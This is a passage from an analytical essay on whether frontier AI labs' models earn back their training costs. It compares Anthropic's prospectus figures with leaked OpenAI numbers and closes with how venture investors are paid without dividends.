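The lab in the bottom row cuts its training budget by 60% every year. It produces cash even though all its models are failures, because it collects revenue from last year's larger model while paying for a smaller one. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from a lab's cash flow alone whether its models are good investments. For example, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $17 billion. Either faster spending on future models or weaker returns on existing ones could produce such a loss.

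m also determines how fast a lab can increase its training budget without outside money. With an m of 2, a lab can double the budget every year from its own income, provided it pays nothing to shareholders. If it wants to multiply the budget by ten, its income covers only a fifth of the cost and investors have to supply the rest. Sales, offices and the staff who serve customers also cost money, and including them lowers m.

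### When one model disappoints

Suppose the third model in Amodei's first example brings in only $5 billion, half of what it cost. The first two models each brought in twice what they cost, for a combined profit of $1.1 billion, but the third lost $5 billion. The lab has spent $11.1 billion on the three models and received $7.2 billion, so it has lost $3.9 billion overall.

The third model accounts for about 90% of everything the lab has ever spent on training, so the lab's first two successes show only how well it invested the other 10%. For the lab to break even overall, the third model would have to bring in $8.9 billion. If it falls 11% short of recovering its cost, the loss wipes out all the profit from the earlier models.

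Amodei compared the industry to a drug company that develops one drug, then ten if the first one works, then a hundred, though he admitted that the real drug market doesn't grow like this. The comparison makes the lab seem safer than it is, because a company with a hundred drugs can survive many failures, while the lab in his example has $10 billion in a single model.

Training the third model could still be the right decision. Suppose it has an even chance of bringing in $20 billion or $5 billion a year from now. The average, $12.5 billion, is worth about $11.4 billion today at a 10% cost of capital, so the model has a net present value of about $1.4 billion. It also has an even chance of losing $5 billion. An investor who owns shares in many companies may accept that risk, but the lab might struggle to raise money for a fourth model if the third loses money.

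Amodei accepts that the industry could overspend. He described two ways the growth in spending might end. Models might become as large as anyone can make them, leaving a big and profitable business, or they might stop improving, and labs would take a one-time loss on their latest round of spending. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (profit-and-loss accounts) identifies two assumptions behind the optimistic case. Each model has to keep earning about twice its cost, and customers have to value each improvement enough to justify spending ten times more on it. The success of earlier, cheaper models doesn't establish that either assumption will hold.

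### A test on GPT-5

The most detailed public test of Amodei's claim uses GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated what OpenAI earned and spent while GPT-5 was its main model. OpenAI does not publish figures for individual models, so they counted everything it sold in that period, including older models and ChatGPT subscriptions. The period lasted about four months, until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

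| Item | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion | Monthly revenue rising from just over $1 billion in July to about $1.7 billion in December |
| Inference compute | $4 billion | A share of the year's inference spending, in proportion to revenue |
| Staff | $1 billion | 40% of pay and share awards, with the rest assigned to research |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion | 2024 spending, scaled up with revenue |
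| Legal, office and administration | $0.2 billion | 2024 spending, multiplied by between 1.6 and 2 |

Subtracting only inference leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion, a gross margin of about 30%. Subtracting all four costs leaves a small loss, with Sevilla and colleagues estimating the operating margin before research at about -5%. When they varied their assumptions in a simulation, the 90% range was 25% to 45% for the gross margin and -30% to 10% for the operating margin. The largest uncertainties were how much of the staff cost belonged to research, how much OpenAI spent on sales in the second half of the year and how much revenue it received.

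These estimates leave out the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI reportedly gives Microsoft under a contract. Sevilla and colleagues excluded the payment because they consider it a division of proceeds between two companies, not a cost of running models. That is reasonable if you want to know whether AI models in general can make money. But the payment would have been about $1.2 billion, enough to turn a rough break-even into a clear loss for OpenAI.

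The figures above come from a March 2026 revision, in which Sevilla and colleagues raised their estimate of inference costs and took the compute used by free users out of sales and marketing. They now describe the operating result before research as roughly break-even. The treatment of free users greatly affects the gross margin, because serving them took 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference compute in 2025. OpenAI's gross margin that year was about 33% with free users included, and would have been about 66% counting only the $4.5 billion or so it spent on serving paying users. The operating margin is the same either way, because it includes both marketing and inference costs.

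#### The cost of developing it

Sevilla and colleagues then compared the $2 billion of gross profit with the cost of research. They estimated that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including $8.3 billion on compute, $4.6 billion on staff and about $1 billion on data. The rest went to offices and other computing costs. To estimate GPT-5's share, they assumed that work on it began after OpenAI released an earlier model, o3, in April 2025. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research between then and GPT-5's release, so the gross profit covered only about 40% of the cost. This makes m about 0.4, far below the 2 or 3 in Amodei's examples.

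They also checked whether including GPT-5.2 would change the result. The model added about $2 billion of gross profit in its first three months as OpenAI's main model, bringing the total to $4 billion, but developing it probably raised research costs to more than $7 billion. They suggest that three more months of sales might have been enough to break even. But at February's rate of $700 million a month, the total would have reached only $6.1 billion.

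OpenAI's accounts make the comparison look worse. According to VKTR, a technology news site, they show research and development spending of $19.18 billion in 2025, about $4 billion more than the estimate. If the same proportion of it fell in the months before GPT-5's release, the research cost was about $6.7 billion. However, a good part of the research cost was share awards rather than cash, about $3.6 billion over the year by Sevilla and colleagues' method. Without these awards, their estimate of GPT-5's research cost falls to roughly $4 billion, which is still twice the gross profit.

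Sevilla and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 lost money over its life, but not that it was a bad investment. A model that fails to earn back its cost can still attract customers, help a lab raise money and contribute to the research for its successors. However, these benefits are much harder to measure than revenue, and Amodei claimed that models bring in more revenue than they cost.

The evidence from Anthropic is more favourable to him. In the second quarter of 2026, the company had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent 48 cents of each dollar on compute, including the compute for training future models. That left about $6 billion, more than the $4.1 billion it spent on research compute in all of 2025. Research from early 2026 contributed to some of the revenue, and staff and other costs used up most of the $6 billion. But if compute is the only cost that counts, Anthropic's spending in 2025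 seems to have paid for itself quickly. So m can evidently differ a lot between labs and from year to year.

### Short product lives

Even a model with a good margin can fail to earn back its cost if a better one replaces it too soon. Google released Gemini 3 Pro within about three months of GPT-5, and Sevilla and colleagues think it arguably surpassed GPT-5's underlying model. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of its current revenue. That share looks more alarming than it is because Anthropic is growing fast. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about two and a half times that of the first, so an older model's share would have fallen by more than half in three months even if its sales had held steady.

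Clouded Judgement's *In Defense of Model Lab Profitability* (2026) suggests measuring how many months of gross profit it takes to cover a model's training cost. The newsletter's author works at Altimeter, an investment firm that owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-5 did poorly by this measure. It earned about $0.5 billion of gross profit a month, so it would have needed ten months to cover $5 billion of research, but OpenAI replaced the model after four.

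The newsletter replies that labs keep selling older models after they release new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was Anthropic's main commercial model for well over a year, and a model that is no longer the best can still serve customers who want something cheaper. An analysis by FutureSearch, a research company, offers some support for this. FutureSearch attributes the rise in OpenAI's overall margin in 2025 to a shift towards cheaper older models and business contracts, rather than to better margins on OpenAI's newest models.

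Selling a model for a second year can make it a much better investment while barely improving the company's cash flow. Suppose each model earns twice its training cost in its first year on sale and an amount equal to that cost in its second. The second year raises its total return from two to three times its cost. But suppose training spending also grows tenfold each year. If the newest model on sale cost T, the company earns 2T from it while spending 10T to train the next one, a loss of 8T. The previous model cost only 0.1T, so its second-year income reduces the loss to 7.9T.

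The newsletter also argues that payback periods are getting shorter because revenue is growing so quickly, but in its own example they get longer. The first model pays for itself in six months when the lab's revenue is $1 billion a year, so it cost $500 million if all revenue counts as gross profit. The next model costs four times as much, $2 billion, but revenue has only tripled, to $3 billion. As a reader pointed out in the comments, that model takes eight months to pay for itself. Payback periods get shorter only if gross profit grows faster than training costs. The author says private data on the labs is reassuring but does not publish it.

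In the interview with Amodei, Patel said that a lab that stopped training new models would make a profit for perhaps two months, then lose its margins because it no longer had the best model. Each model could still make money if it sold well enough to earn back its cost in a short life, but the lab could not stop investing and keep collecting profits from the models it had. Amodei answered that training budgets will eventually stop growing so quickly. In the terms used here, g would fall below m while the lab kept training new models.

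### Cheap rivals

Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up each finished model, so anyone with suitable computers can run it without paying for the training. Dubach argues that a $10 billion model may never earn back its cost if an open-weight model can match it six months later.

Open-weight models can be much cheaper. Labs price text by the token, a word or part of a word. Readers discussing *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compared $25 per million tokens of output from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. DeepSeek's price was a temporary discount from $3.48, which widened the gap from about sevenfold to nearly thirtyfold. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* found a thirtyfold gap in the price of input, between $3.00 per million tokens for Claude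 Sonnet 4.5 and $0.10 for Qwen 3.5-35B, an open-weight model that matched it on selected tests, though matching a model on tests is much easier than replacing it in a customer's business.

Price cuts reduce m quickly because they don't reduce the cost of inference. In Amodei's second example, a model that cost $1 billion to train has revenue of $4 billion and inference costs of $1 billion, so m is 3. If competition halves the price and usage stays the same, revenue falls to $2 billion and m falls to 1, which means the lab only recovers what it spent on training. To bring m back to 3 at the lower price, customers would have to use the model three times as much.

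Clouded Judgement expects businesses to keep paying for the labs' models. Companies want support and guarantees of reliability, and running an open-weight model takes computers and skilled staff. They also build up instructions, tests and software around one model, which makes switching hard. The same reader who corrected the payback sum disputed this last point, noting that many companies already design their software to send each task to whichever model suits it best. Clouded Judgement concedes that some customers build a first version with a lab's model and then move to a cheaper open-weight one for heavy use. Losing these customers is a particular worry because labs need large volumes to spread their fixed costs.

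Anthropic's revenue rose almost fifteenfold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, even though customers already had cheap alternatives. But a lab has to decide how much to spend on its next model before it knows how good the alternatives will be when that model goes on sale.

### Research that serves several models

Calculating the profit on each model requires knowing what it cost. A lab can identify the cost of a final training run, but it also pays for experiments, failed attempts, data and researchers whose work may improve several generations of models. Sevilla and colleagues admit that there is no clean way to divide these costs among models. Counting the earlier work on o1 and o3 that benefited GPT-5 would raise its share, while excluding some of the research done before its release that will help later models would lower it.

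The $5 billion they assigned to GPT-5 could therefore be too high or too low. If half of it belonged to later models, the $2 billion gross profit would cover 80% of GPT-5's cost instead of 40%, and if 60% did, GPT-5 would break even. If GPT-5's fair share of earlier research added another $5 billion, the gross profit would cover only 20%.

This gives labs a lot of room to make their models look profitable. A lab can count only the final training run as the cost of a model and treat everything else as an investment in the future. Each model may then appear to make money, while no model's account includes the shared research. If a lab moves research costs from one model to the next, it also raises the amount the next model has to earn. Adding up the gross profit and research costs of several generations avoids most of the problem, because research that helped any of them counts once. But it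 doesn't settle how to count the latest research, which hasn't had time to earn anything.

### Expensing and capitalising research

Accountants have two ways to record a cost that may bring benefits later. *Expensing* means subtracting all of it from profit immediately. *Capitalising* means recording it as an asset and subtracting it gradually over the years it is useful, as companies do with servers. American accounting rules generally require companies to expense research and development, with exceptions for some software. The per-model view is closer to capitalising, because it subtracts the cost of each model from the revenue it later brings in.

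The two methods produce very different results for the lab in Amodei's first example. The table assumes that each model is useful for one year, that the third model earns back only half its cost, and that the lab then stops training. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Training | Profit if expensed | Profit if capitalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 0.1 | -0.1 | 0 |
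| 2024 | 0.2 | 1.0 | -0.8 | +0.1 |
| 2025 | 2.0 | 10.0 | -8.0 | +1.0 |
| 2026 | 5.0 | 0 | +5.0 | -5.0 |
| Total | 7.2 | 11.1 | -3.9 | -3.9 |

If the lab expenses its training, it reports its largest loss in 2025, after two successful models, and a $5 billion profit in 2026, the year its most expensive model fails. If it capitalises training, it reports each model's profit or loss in the year the model succeeds or fails. The lab's cash flow each year is the same under both methods, and in this example it equals the profit or loss reported under expensing.

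If a lab spent T on training last year, spends gT this year, and earns mT this year before training costs, its profit this year is (m - g)T if it expenses training and (m - 1)T if it capitalises it. The difference, (g - 1)T, is the increase in training spending since last year. A lab that spends the same amount every year would report the same profit either way, but one that multiplies its spending by ten reports a profit lower by nine times last year's training budget if it expenses training.

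The stricter rule makes sense because nobody knows in advance what research will be worth. A company that capitalises research has to guess how long it will stay useful, and an optimistic guess can hide a loss. Suppose OpenAI had capitalised $5 billion of research on GPT-5 and assumed that it would last a year. Over the first four months, it would have subtracted about $1.7 billion from the $2 billion of gross profit and shown a profit. When GPT-5.2 replaced the model, OpenAI would still have had $3.3 billion of the research cost on its books. If it had assumed a four-month life, it would have subtracted the whole $5 billion and shown a loss of $3 billion.

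Expensing explains only part of OpenAI's losses. OpenAI's operating loss for 2025 was $20.92 billion, according to VKTR. Sevilla and colleagues assume that OpenAI's research spending was growing about 2.3-fold a year, which would put its 2024 spending at roughly $8.3 billion. If OpenAI had capitalised its research and assumed that each year's work paid off in the next, it would have subtracted that $8.3 billion in 2025 instead of the $19.18 billion it spent on research that year, and its operating loss would have been about $10 billion. Even with no research costs, OpenAI would have lost about $1.7 billion, because its other costs of $14.8 billion exceeded its revenue.

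## What Anthropic and OpenAI earn, spend and keep

By late 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered nearly all of its spending, including research. OpenAI's revenue covered less than half of its spending, and investors funded the rest.

The evidence on Anthropic is much better than the evidence on OpenAI. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results on 2 November. Rijo notes that the interim accounts are unaudited, but a company is legally responsible for what it states in a prospectus. OpenAI is still private, so its recent figures come from leaks of what it told investors.

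### Anthropic's operating result

Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025, and more than $4.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. The table shows 2026 so far, in billions of dollars. The first-quarter profit figures are the first-half figures minus the second-quarter figures.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
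| Growth on previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | 6.40 | 10.58 | 17.52 |
| Operating profit | -1.67 | +0.97 | -0.57 |
| Adjusted operating profit | about -0.6 | about +2.2 | about +2.5 |

Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and expenses by $6.9 billion, which turned a $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss. The prospectus, as quoted by Rijo, gives two main causes: $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations.

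Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The effect of the short-term compute is harder to measure, because Anthropic needed the capacity and could have avoided only the premium over the price of a long contract. According to the prospectus, short-term compute costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year commitments. If the same capacity had cost $4.4 billion on a long contract, Anthropic would have broken even, even with the donation charge included. A premium of about 13% would therefore account for the whole loss.

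Anthropic paid the premium because demand was higher than it expected. It usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). The lab in Amodei's simplified example lost money by overestimating demand. The third quarter shows that underestimating demand can also be expensive if a lab buys extra capacity at short notice instead of turning customers away.

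Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to Nolan's report on the filing. That is slightly more than the operating loss, but lower prices probably brought in some additional use, so the loss shouldn't be blamed on the cuts.

### What the adjusted margin leaves out

Anthropic also reports an *adjusted* operating margin, which was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third. According to Sacra, a company that researches private businesses, this figure excludes pay in shares and non-cash charitable contributions. It still includes the costs of training, other research and the expensive short-term compute, so it is not the margin Anthropic would have if it stopped building new models.

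In the third quarter the adjustment was about $3.1 billion, the difference between a $2.5 billion profit and a $0.6 billion loss. The donation programme accounts for $2.0 billion of that, and the remaining $1.1 billion or so is mostly or entirely share-based pay.

Share-based pay uses no cash, so the adjusted figure, which leaves it out, is a better guide to whether Anthropic can pay its bills. But share-based pay is still a real cost to shareholders, because employees accept shares in place of wages and each new share leaves existing shareholders with a smaller fraction of the company. The donation charge is more plausibly unusual, although employees may well make more donations for the company to match.

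### Why the net loss was $23.3 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was about 40 times its operating loss. Most of the difference came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares.

Suppose investors lend a company $10 billion through notes that will convert into a billion shares. If the share price rises from $10 to $30, the notes are worth $30 billion, the value of the shares their holders will receive. A company that carries the notes at their current value then records a $20 billion loss, even though it has paid out no money. The faster the company's value rises, the larger the loss it reports. When the notes convert, the company issues the shares and no longer owes the debt.

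The Associated Press reported that this kind of adjustment accounted for $94 billion of a $104 billion net loss in the first nine months of 2026. The first-half adjustment was $72.4 billion, so the third quarter's was about $22 billion. Mowshowitz dismisses the losses on the notes because he thinks the notes have effectively already converted.

The losses reflect a transfer of value from existing shareholders to the lenders, and do not show that customers pay too little for Claude. In the example, the lenders receive $30 billion of shares for $10 billion. If the company had been able to wait and sell shares at $30, it could have raised the same $10 billion by issuing a third as many.

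In earlier results, Anthropic's net loss was a poor guide to how much cash it used. In the first nine months of 2025, it had a net loss of $25.1 billion, according to a CNBC report that Tsai quotes, but its operations used only about $2 billion in cash, according to Sacra. For the whole of 2025, the net loss was almost $42 billion, up from about $8.3 billion in 2024, according to documents described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The losses for the two years total about $50 billion, several times the cash Anthropic used.

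### Where Anthropic's money goes

Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, according to Tully, or a little over half of its operating expenses. Share-based pay and non-cash donations came to about $1.2 billion. The remaining $3.8 billion or so covered cash salaries, sales, administration and everything else.

Some of that remainder goes to other technology companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to Claude through their cloud services and keep part of the price, which Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, calls a "house take". Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, so it records their share as a cost.

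The $5.6 billion covers both training and inference, so inference cost Anthropic at most that much. At that maximum, $6.0 billion of the quarter's $11.6 billion in revenue would have been left, a margin of 52% before other direct costs such as the partners' cut. If Anthropic divided its compute as Epoch AI estimated for 2025, with 60% for research and 40% for inference, inference cost about $2.2 billion and the margin was about 81%. The true margin is probably lower than 81%, because revenue grew much faster than compute spending, so inference likely took a larger share of compute.

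Compute spending has still grown very quickly. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 add up to $6.8 billion, and Anthropic spent more than four-fifths as much in a single quarter of 2026.

The third quarter is less clear. Of the $17.5 billion in expenses, $5.0 billion was short-term compute, $2.0 billion was the donation charge and about $1.1 billion was the rest of the adjustment. That leaves about $9.4 billion for compute on long contracts, cash salaries, sales and other costs. Total compute spending must have been well above the second quarter's $5.6 billion unless Anthropic sharply cut its use of the capacity it already had, which is unlikely because it was short of capacity.

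### What the $3.9 billion of cash flow measures

Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, before equipment purchases. Tully subtracts the $482 million Anthropic spent on equipment to get free cash flow of about $3.45 billion.

The operating loss for the same six months was $693 million. The table shows, in billions of dollars, how cash flow was positive despite that loss.

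| Step | Amount | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | | -0.69 |
| Share-based pay and other non-cash charges | +2.31 | +1.62 |
| Interest on cash and investments | +1.1 | +2.7 |
| Timing of payments, depreciation and other items | +1.2 | +3.93 |
| Equipment purchases | -0.48 | +3.45 |

Under American accounting rules, interest received counts as operating cash flow, even when a company earns it on money raised from investors. Kedrosky reports that Anthropic earned $1.1 billion of interest in the half-year, more than its operating loss. If Anthropic received all of that interest in cash during the period, it would account for nearly a third of free cash flow. The interest will shrink as Anthropic spends its reserves.

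The $1.2 billion in the fourth row is what remains after the other items, and it includes customer prepayments. Depreciation and Anthropic's unpaid supplier bills would increase it, while sales that customers had not yet paid for would reduce it. Prepayments could therefore have been larger or smaller than $1.2 billion. Kedrosky notes that about 80% of first-half revenue came from customers who pay based on how much they use. That probably leaves less room for large advance payments than annual subscriptions would.

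If Anthropic had paid its staff and made its donations entirely in cash, its free cash flow would have fallen from $3.45 billion to about $1.1 billion. If it had also earned no interest on its bank balance, free cash flow would have been roughly zero. Anthropic could have spent the surplus, but the surplus depended on employees accepting shares and on interest from the very large sum investors had supplied.

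Anthropic's operating cash flow for the first nine months was $6.6 billion, according to Sacra, so the third quarter added about $2.7 billion despite the operating loss. Share-based pay and non-cash donations were about $3.1 billion, nearly as large as the difference between the operating loss and the operating cash flow. If Anthropic earned 4% a year on its cash, interest would have been about $1.3 billion for the quarter, or nearly half of the operating cash flow. Free cash flow was lower than operating cash flow by the amount Anthropic spent on equipment. That spending may grow much larger, because Tully reports that Anthropic plans to buy chips for some data centres instead of renting them.

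### Anthropic's reserves and dividend policy

At the end of June 2026, Anthropic held $112 billion in cash and $19 billion in short-term investments, by Kedrosky's count. According to Williams, only two companies other than banks held more, Google and Berkshire Hathaway. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in "liquidity" by the end of September, but that total includes money it could borrow through a credit line.

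Anthropic had raised $141 billion since its founding and still held $131 billion, so negative free cash flow and any share buybacks had used up only about $10 billion over the company's life. Because free cash flow was positive by $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026, the total used up by the end of 2025 was probably between $13 billion and $14 billion. That is very little for a company whose quarterly revenue had reached $11.6 billion, and it makes the large net losses look even less informative.

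24/7 Wall St. reports that the prospectus rules out dividends in the near term, a common position for a company selling shares to the public for the first time. Cooley, a law firm that advises on such sales, offers sample wording in which a company says it will "retain all available funds and future earnings, if any". Available funds would include cash from investors, and future earnings would come from the business, so a company using this wording would be telling buyers not to expect dividends from either source.

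The law probably would not stop Anthropic from paying a dividend. The company had net losses in both 2025 and the first nine months of 2026, so it could not rely on Delaware's test based on recent profits and would have to pay out of surplus. Its convertible notes count as a liability while they are outstanding, and their rising value reduces the surplus on its balance sheet. Once the notes convert, that liability disappears, and the company would have well over $100 billion in cash and investments against its remaining debts.

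A dividend would also have been tiny. If Anthropic had paid out all of its free cash flow from the first half of the year, shareholders would have received about 36 cents for every $100 of shares, based on the $965 billion valuation investors gave it in May. Shareholders who value the company that highly are unlikely to be buying it for this year's cash.

Anthropic has committed to spend $70 billion on compute and infrastructure over the 12 months after the filing, according to the Associated Press. Operating cash flow before these payments might not cover the whole amount if it stayed near its current level, in which case money from the November share sale would help pay the rest.

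### What OpenAI has told investors

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, according to a leak published in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. That was nearly 50% more than in the second quarter, so OpenAI grew slightly faster than Anthropic over those three months.

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss also rose, from about $10.1 billion to about $10.9 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) derives the latter figure from margins reported by The Wall Street Journal. The adjusted margin improved from -150% to -109%, so OpenAI lost less per dollar of revenue, but revenue grew enough to increase the total loss.

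OpenAI's adjusted figure, like Anthropic's, excludes share-based pay. This pay was $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to people familiar with the matter cited by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the operating loss to about $13.5 billion and total operating costs to about $23.5 billion, roughly $6 billion more than Anthropic's.

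Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gross margin was about 33% in 2025. The margins leaked in 2026 are operating margins, which also subtract research spending. An improvement from -150% to -109% could therefore come from cheaper inference, higher prices or revenue growing faster than research spending.

Leaked figures also need care because annualised revenue changes a lot with the choice of period and method. It is revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a full year, and it is usually higher than the revenue a fast-growing company has recorded. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) says that in October OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives $40 billion for OpenAI and $68 billion for Anthropic, whose annualised figure in October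 was $80 billion.

None of these figures measures cash. But OpenAI's free cash flow could have been positive only if prepayments, unpaid bills and depreciation had together exceeded $10.9 billion in the quarter, which is more than the company's revenue for that period. OpenAI therefore almost certainly had no surplus to distribute.

OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in March 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. Its adjusted losses for the next two quarters add up to $21 billion, about 17% of that amount. If OpenAI used cash at the rate of its third-quarter adjusted loss, the $122 billion would last about eleven quarters. This assumes that investors pay in the full sum and that OpenAI's spending stops growing, neither of which is certain.

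### The two labs compared

The next table compares the companies' third-quarter figures, in billions of dollars. Anthropic's come from its prospectus. OpenAI's are leaked or calculated from leaks, except for the amount it raised in March.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (leaked) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 | about 10 |
| Growth on previous quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating profit | +2.5 | -10.9 |
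| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | -109% |
| Costs left out of the adjusted figure | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Operating profit | -0.6 | -13.5 |
| Largest private funding round of 2026 | 65 (May) | 122 (March) |

The two companies' revenue figures are not fully comparable because, as 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) explains, Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through some of them. Suppose a customer pays $100 through a partner that keeps $20, and the lab's other costs are $70. If the lab counts the full price, it reports revenue of $100 and costs of $90. If it counts only its own share, it reports revenue of $80 and costs of $70. Its profit is $10 either way, but its margin is 10% under the first method and 12.5% under the second.

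This difference exaggerates Anthropic's lead in revenue but doesn't affect operating profit in dollars, which differed by about $13 billion between the labs in a single quarter. Only large errors in the leaked figures would change the conclusion about which company was close to covering its costs.

In the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue covered 48% of its costs, while Anthropic's covered 118%. OpenAI received $10 billion in revenue and spent about $20.9 billion. Anthropic received $17.0 billion and spent about $14.4 billion. The spending figures exclude share-based pay and Anthropic's non-cash donations.

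The two companies therefore pay no dividends for different reasons. Anthropic retained a modest surplus in the first half of 2026, which its directors could have paid out without selling shares to replace the money. OpenAI had no surplus, so it could have paid a dividend only by giving some investors cash that others had just put in. A shareholder who wanted money back from OpenAI would first have to persuade it to spend less or charge more.

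The gap may not last. Anthropic's surplus was small compared with its revenue, and one quarter of expensive compute helped push it back into an operating loss. OpenAI's margin was improving quickly. The figures don't show which company was investing more wisely.

### Whether raised cash counts as reinvestment

Nearly all of Anthropic's cash came from investors, and the company has not spent most of it, so the cash is neither saved profit nor reinvestment. 24/7 Wall St. comes close to treating it as saved profit when it describes every dollar of revenue as earmarked for reinvestment.

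The objection is right about Anthropic's bank balance. The company's free cash flow in the first half of 2026 was $3.45 billion, less than 3% of the $131 billion it held in June, and over its life it has used more cash than it has generated. Much of its revenue also can't be reinvested because it pays for inference, salaries and other costs of serving existing customers.

But Anthropic does reinvest revenue in another way, by spending it on training and research. It records this spending as an expense, so the money never appears as profit, and none of it accumulates as cash because it has been spent. In the second quarter of 2026, customers paid enough to cover all of this spending and still leave $974 million. At OpenAI, customers might have covered the cost of running today's models, but investors had to pay for much of the research.

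The source of the money matters less in deciding how to use it. A company can spend money from investors or customers on compute, or return it to shareholders.

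## How venture investors are paid without dividends

Early investors in a company that pays no dividends make their money by selling their shares, which is called an *exit*. The cash usually comes from the buyer, so an investor can earn a very large return from a business that has never made a profit.

### One investment from purchase to sale

Suppose a venture fund, which buys shares in young companies, pays a company $100 million for 10 million new shares. The company now has 100 million shares, so the fund owns 10% of it. Over the next few years, the company sells about 43 million more new shares to other investors, and the fund's stake falls to 7%, a reduction known as dilution.

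Six years after the fund invested, another company buys the business for $20 billion. The fund receives 7% of the price, or $1.4 billion. That is 14 times what it invested, a return of about 55% a year. The business is worth 20 times as much as when the fund invested, but part of the increase belongs to the investors who bought the later shares.

Dividends would have made little difference to this result. A $100 million dividend would have paid the fund $10 million soon after it invested, but only $7 million after the dilution.

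Now suppose the company has a spare $100 million two years before the sale, when the fund owns 7%. The table compares the possible uses of the money, assuming the fund's backers could earn 10% a year by investing a dividend.

| Use of the $100 million | Worth to the fund at the sale |
|---|---|
| Dividend | $8.5m |
| Spending that adds $50m to the sale price | $3.5m |
| Spending that adds $121m to the sale price | $8.5m |
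| Spending that adds $300m to the sale price | $21m |

The fund prefers any spending that adds more than $121 million to the sale price. This is the net present value rule again, with the sale price in place of the project's future cash.

Spending on growth can pass this test long before it earns a profit, because buyers often value a fast-growing company as a multiple of its revenue. If this company has yearly revenue of $1 billion when it sells for $20 billion, the multiple is 20. At that multiple, a project that adds $15 million of yearly revenue adds $300 million to the price, provided buyers expect the new revenue to eventually be as profitable as the rest.

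### Why a fund needs a few very large winners

A venture fund invests money that comes mostly from large institutions, such as pension funds and university endowments, and it commonly lasts about ten years. By then, the managers are supposed to have sold the fund's holdings and returned the proceeds. Even if the company in the example had paid a $100 million dividend every year for ten years, the fund would have received no more than the $100 million it put in.

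The managers charge a yearly fee and keep part of the gains, known as carried interest. Huether, Robinson and colleagues (2017) give the standard terms as a fee of 2% to 2.5% of the money investors have committed, plus 20% to 25% of the net return on investments the fund has sold. The fee often falls in later years. In *The Economics of Private Equity Funds*, Metrick and Yasuda (2010) examined the records of 238 funds raised between 1993 and 2006, including venture funds and funds that buy whole companies. They estimated that about two-thirds of managers' expected earnings did not depend on performance.

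Suppose a fund raises $1 billion and charges 2% a year for ten years. The fees come to $200 million, leaving $800 million to invest, and the managers put $100 million into each of eight companies. Four return nothing, three return what the fund paid, and the eighth is the company that sold for $20 billion. The fund collects $1.7 billion in total. The managers keep 20% of the $700 million gain, and the fund's investors receive $1.56 billion.

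| Outcome | Fund collects | Its investors receive |
|---|---|---|
| As described | $1,700m | $1,560m |
| Best company only returns its $100m | $400m | $400m |
| The three middling companies return twice as much | $2,000m | $1,800m |
| Best company sells for twice as much | $3,100m | $2,680m |

Without its one big winner, the fund would lose 60% of its investors' money. Doubling that company's sale price would also add far more to the fund's returns than doubling the prices of all three middling ones. A fund manager therefore has good reason to want a potential winner to spend everything it can on growth, even if this makes the company riskier.

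This isn't a very good fund, even with a return of 14 times on one company. If its investors waited six years on average for their money, $1.56 billion is a return of less than 8% a year, because the gain on that company had to cover the losses on the failures and the fees.

### Preferred shares and their unpaid dividends

Venture investors often have a contractual claim to dividends. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2003) studied the contracts for 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. In 204 of these investments, the investors received convertible preferred shares. The owner of a convertible preferred share can keep its special rights or give them up by converting it into a common share, the kind founders and staff hold.

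The main special right is the *liquidation preference*, a claim to be paid before the common shareholders if the company closes or someone buys it. In more than 98% of the investments, this claim was at least the amount the investors had put in.

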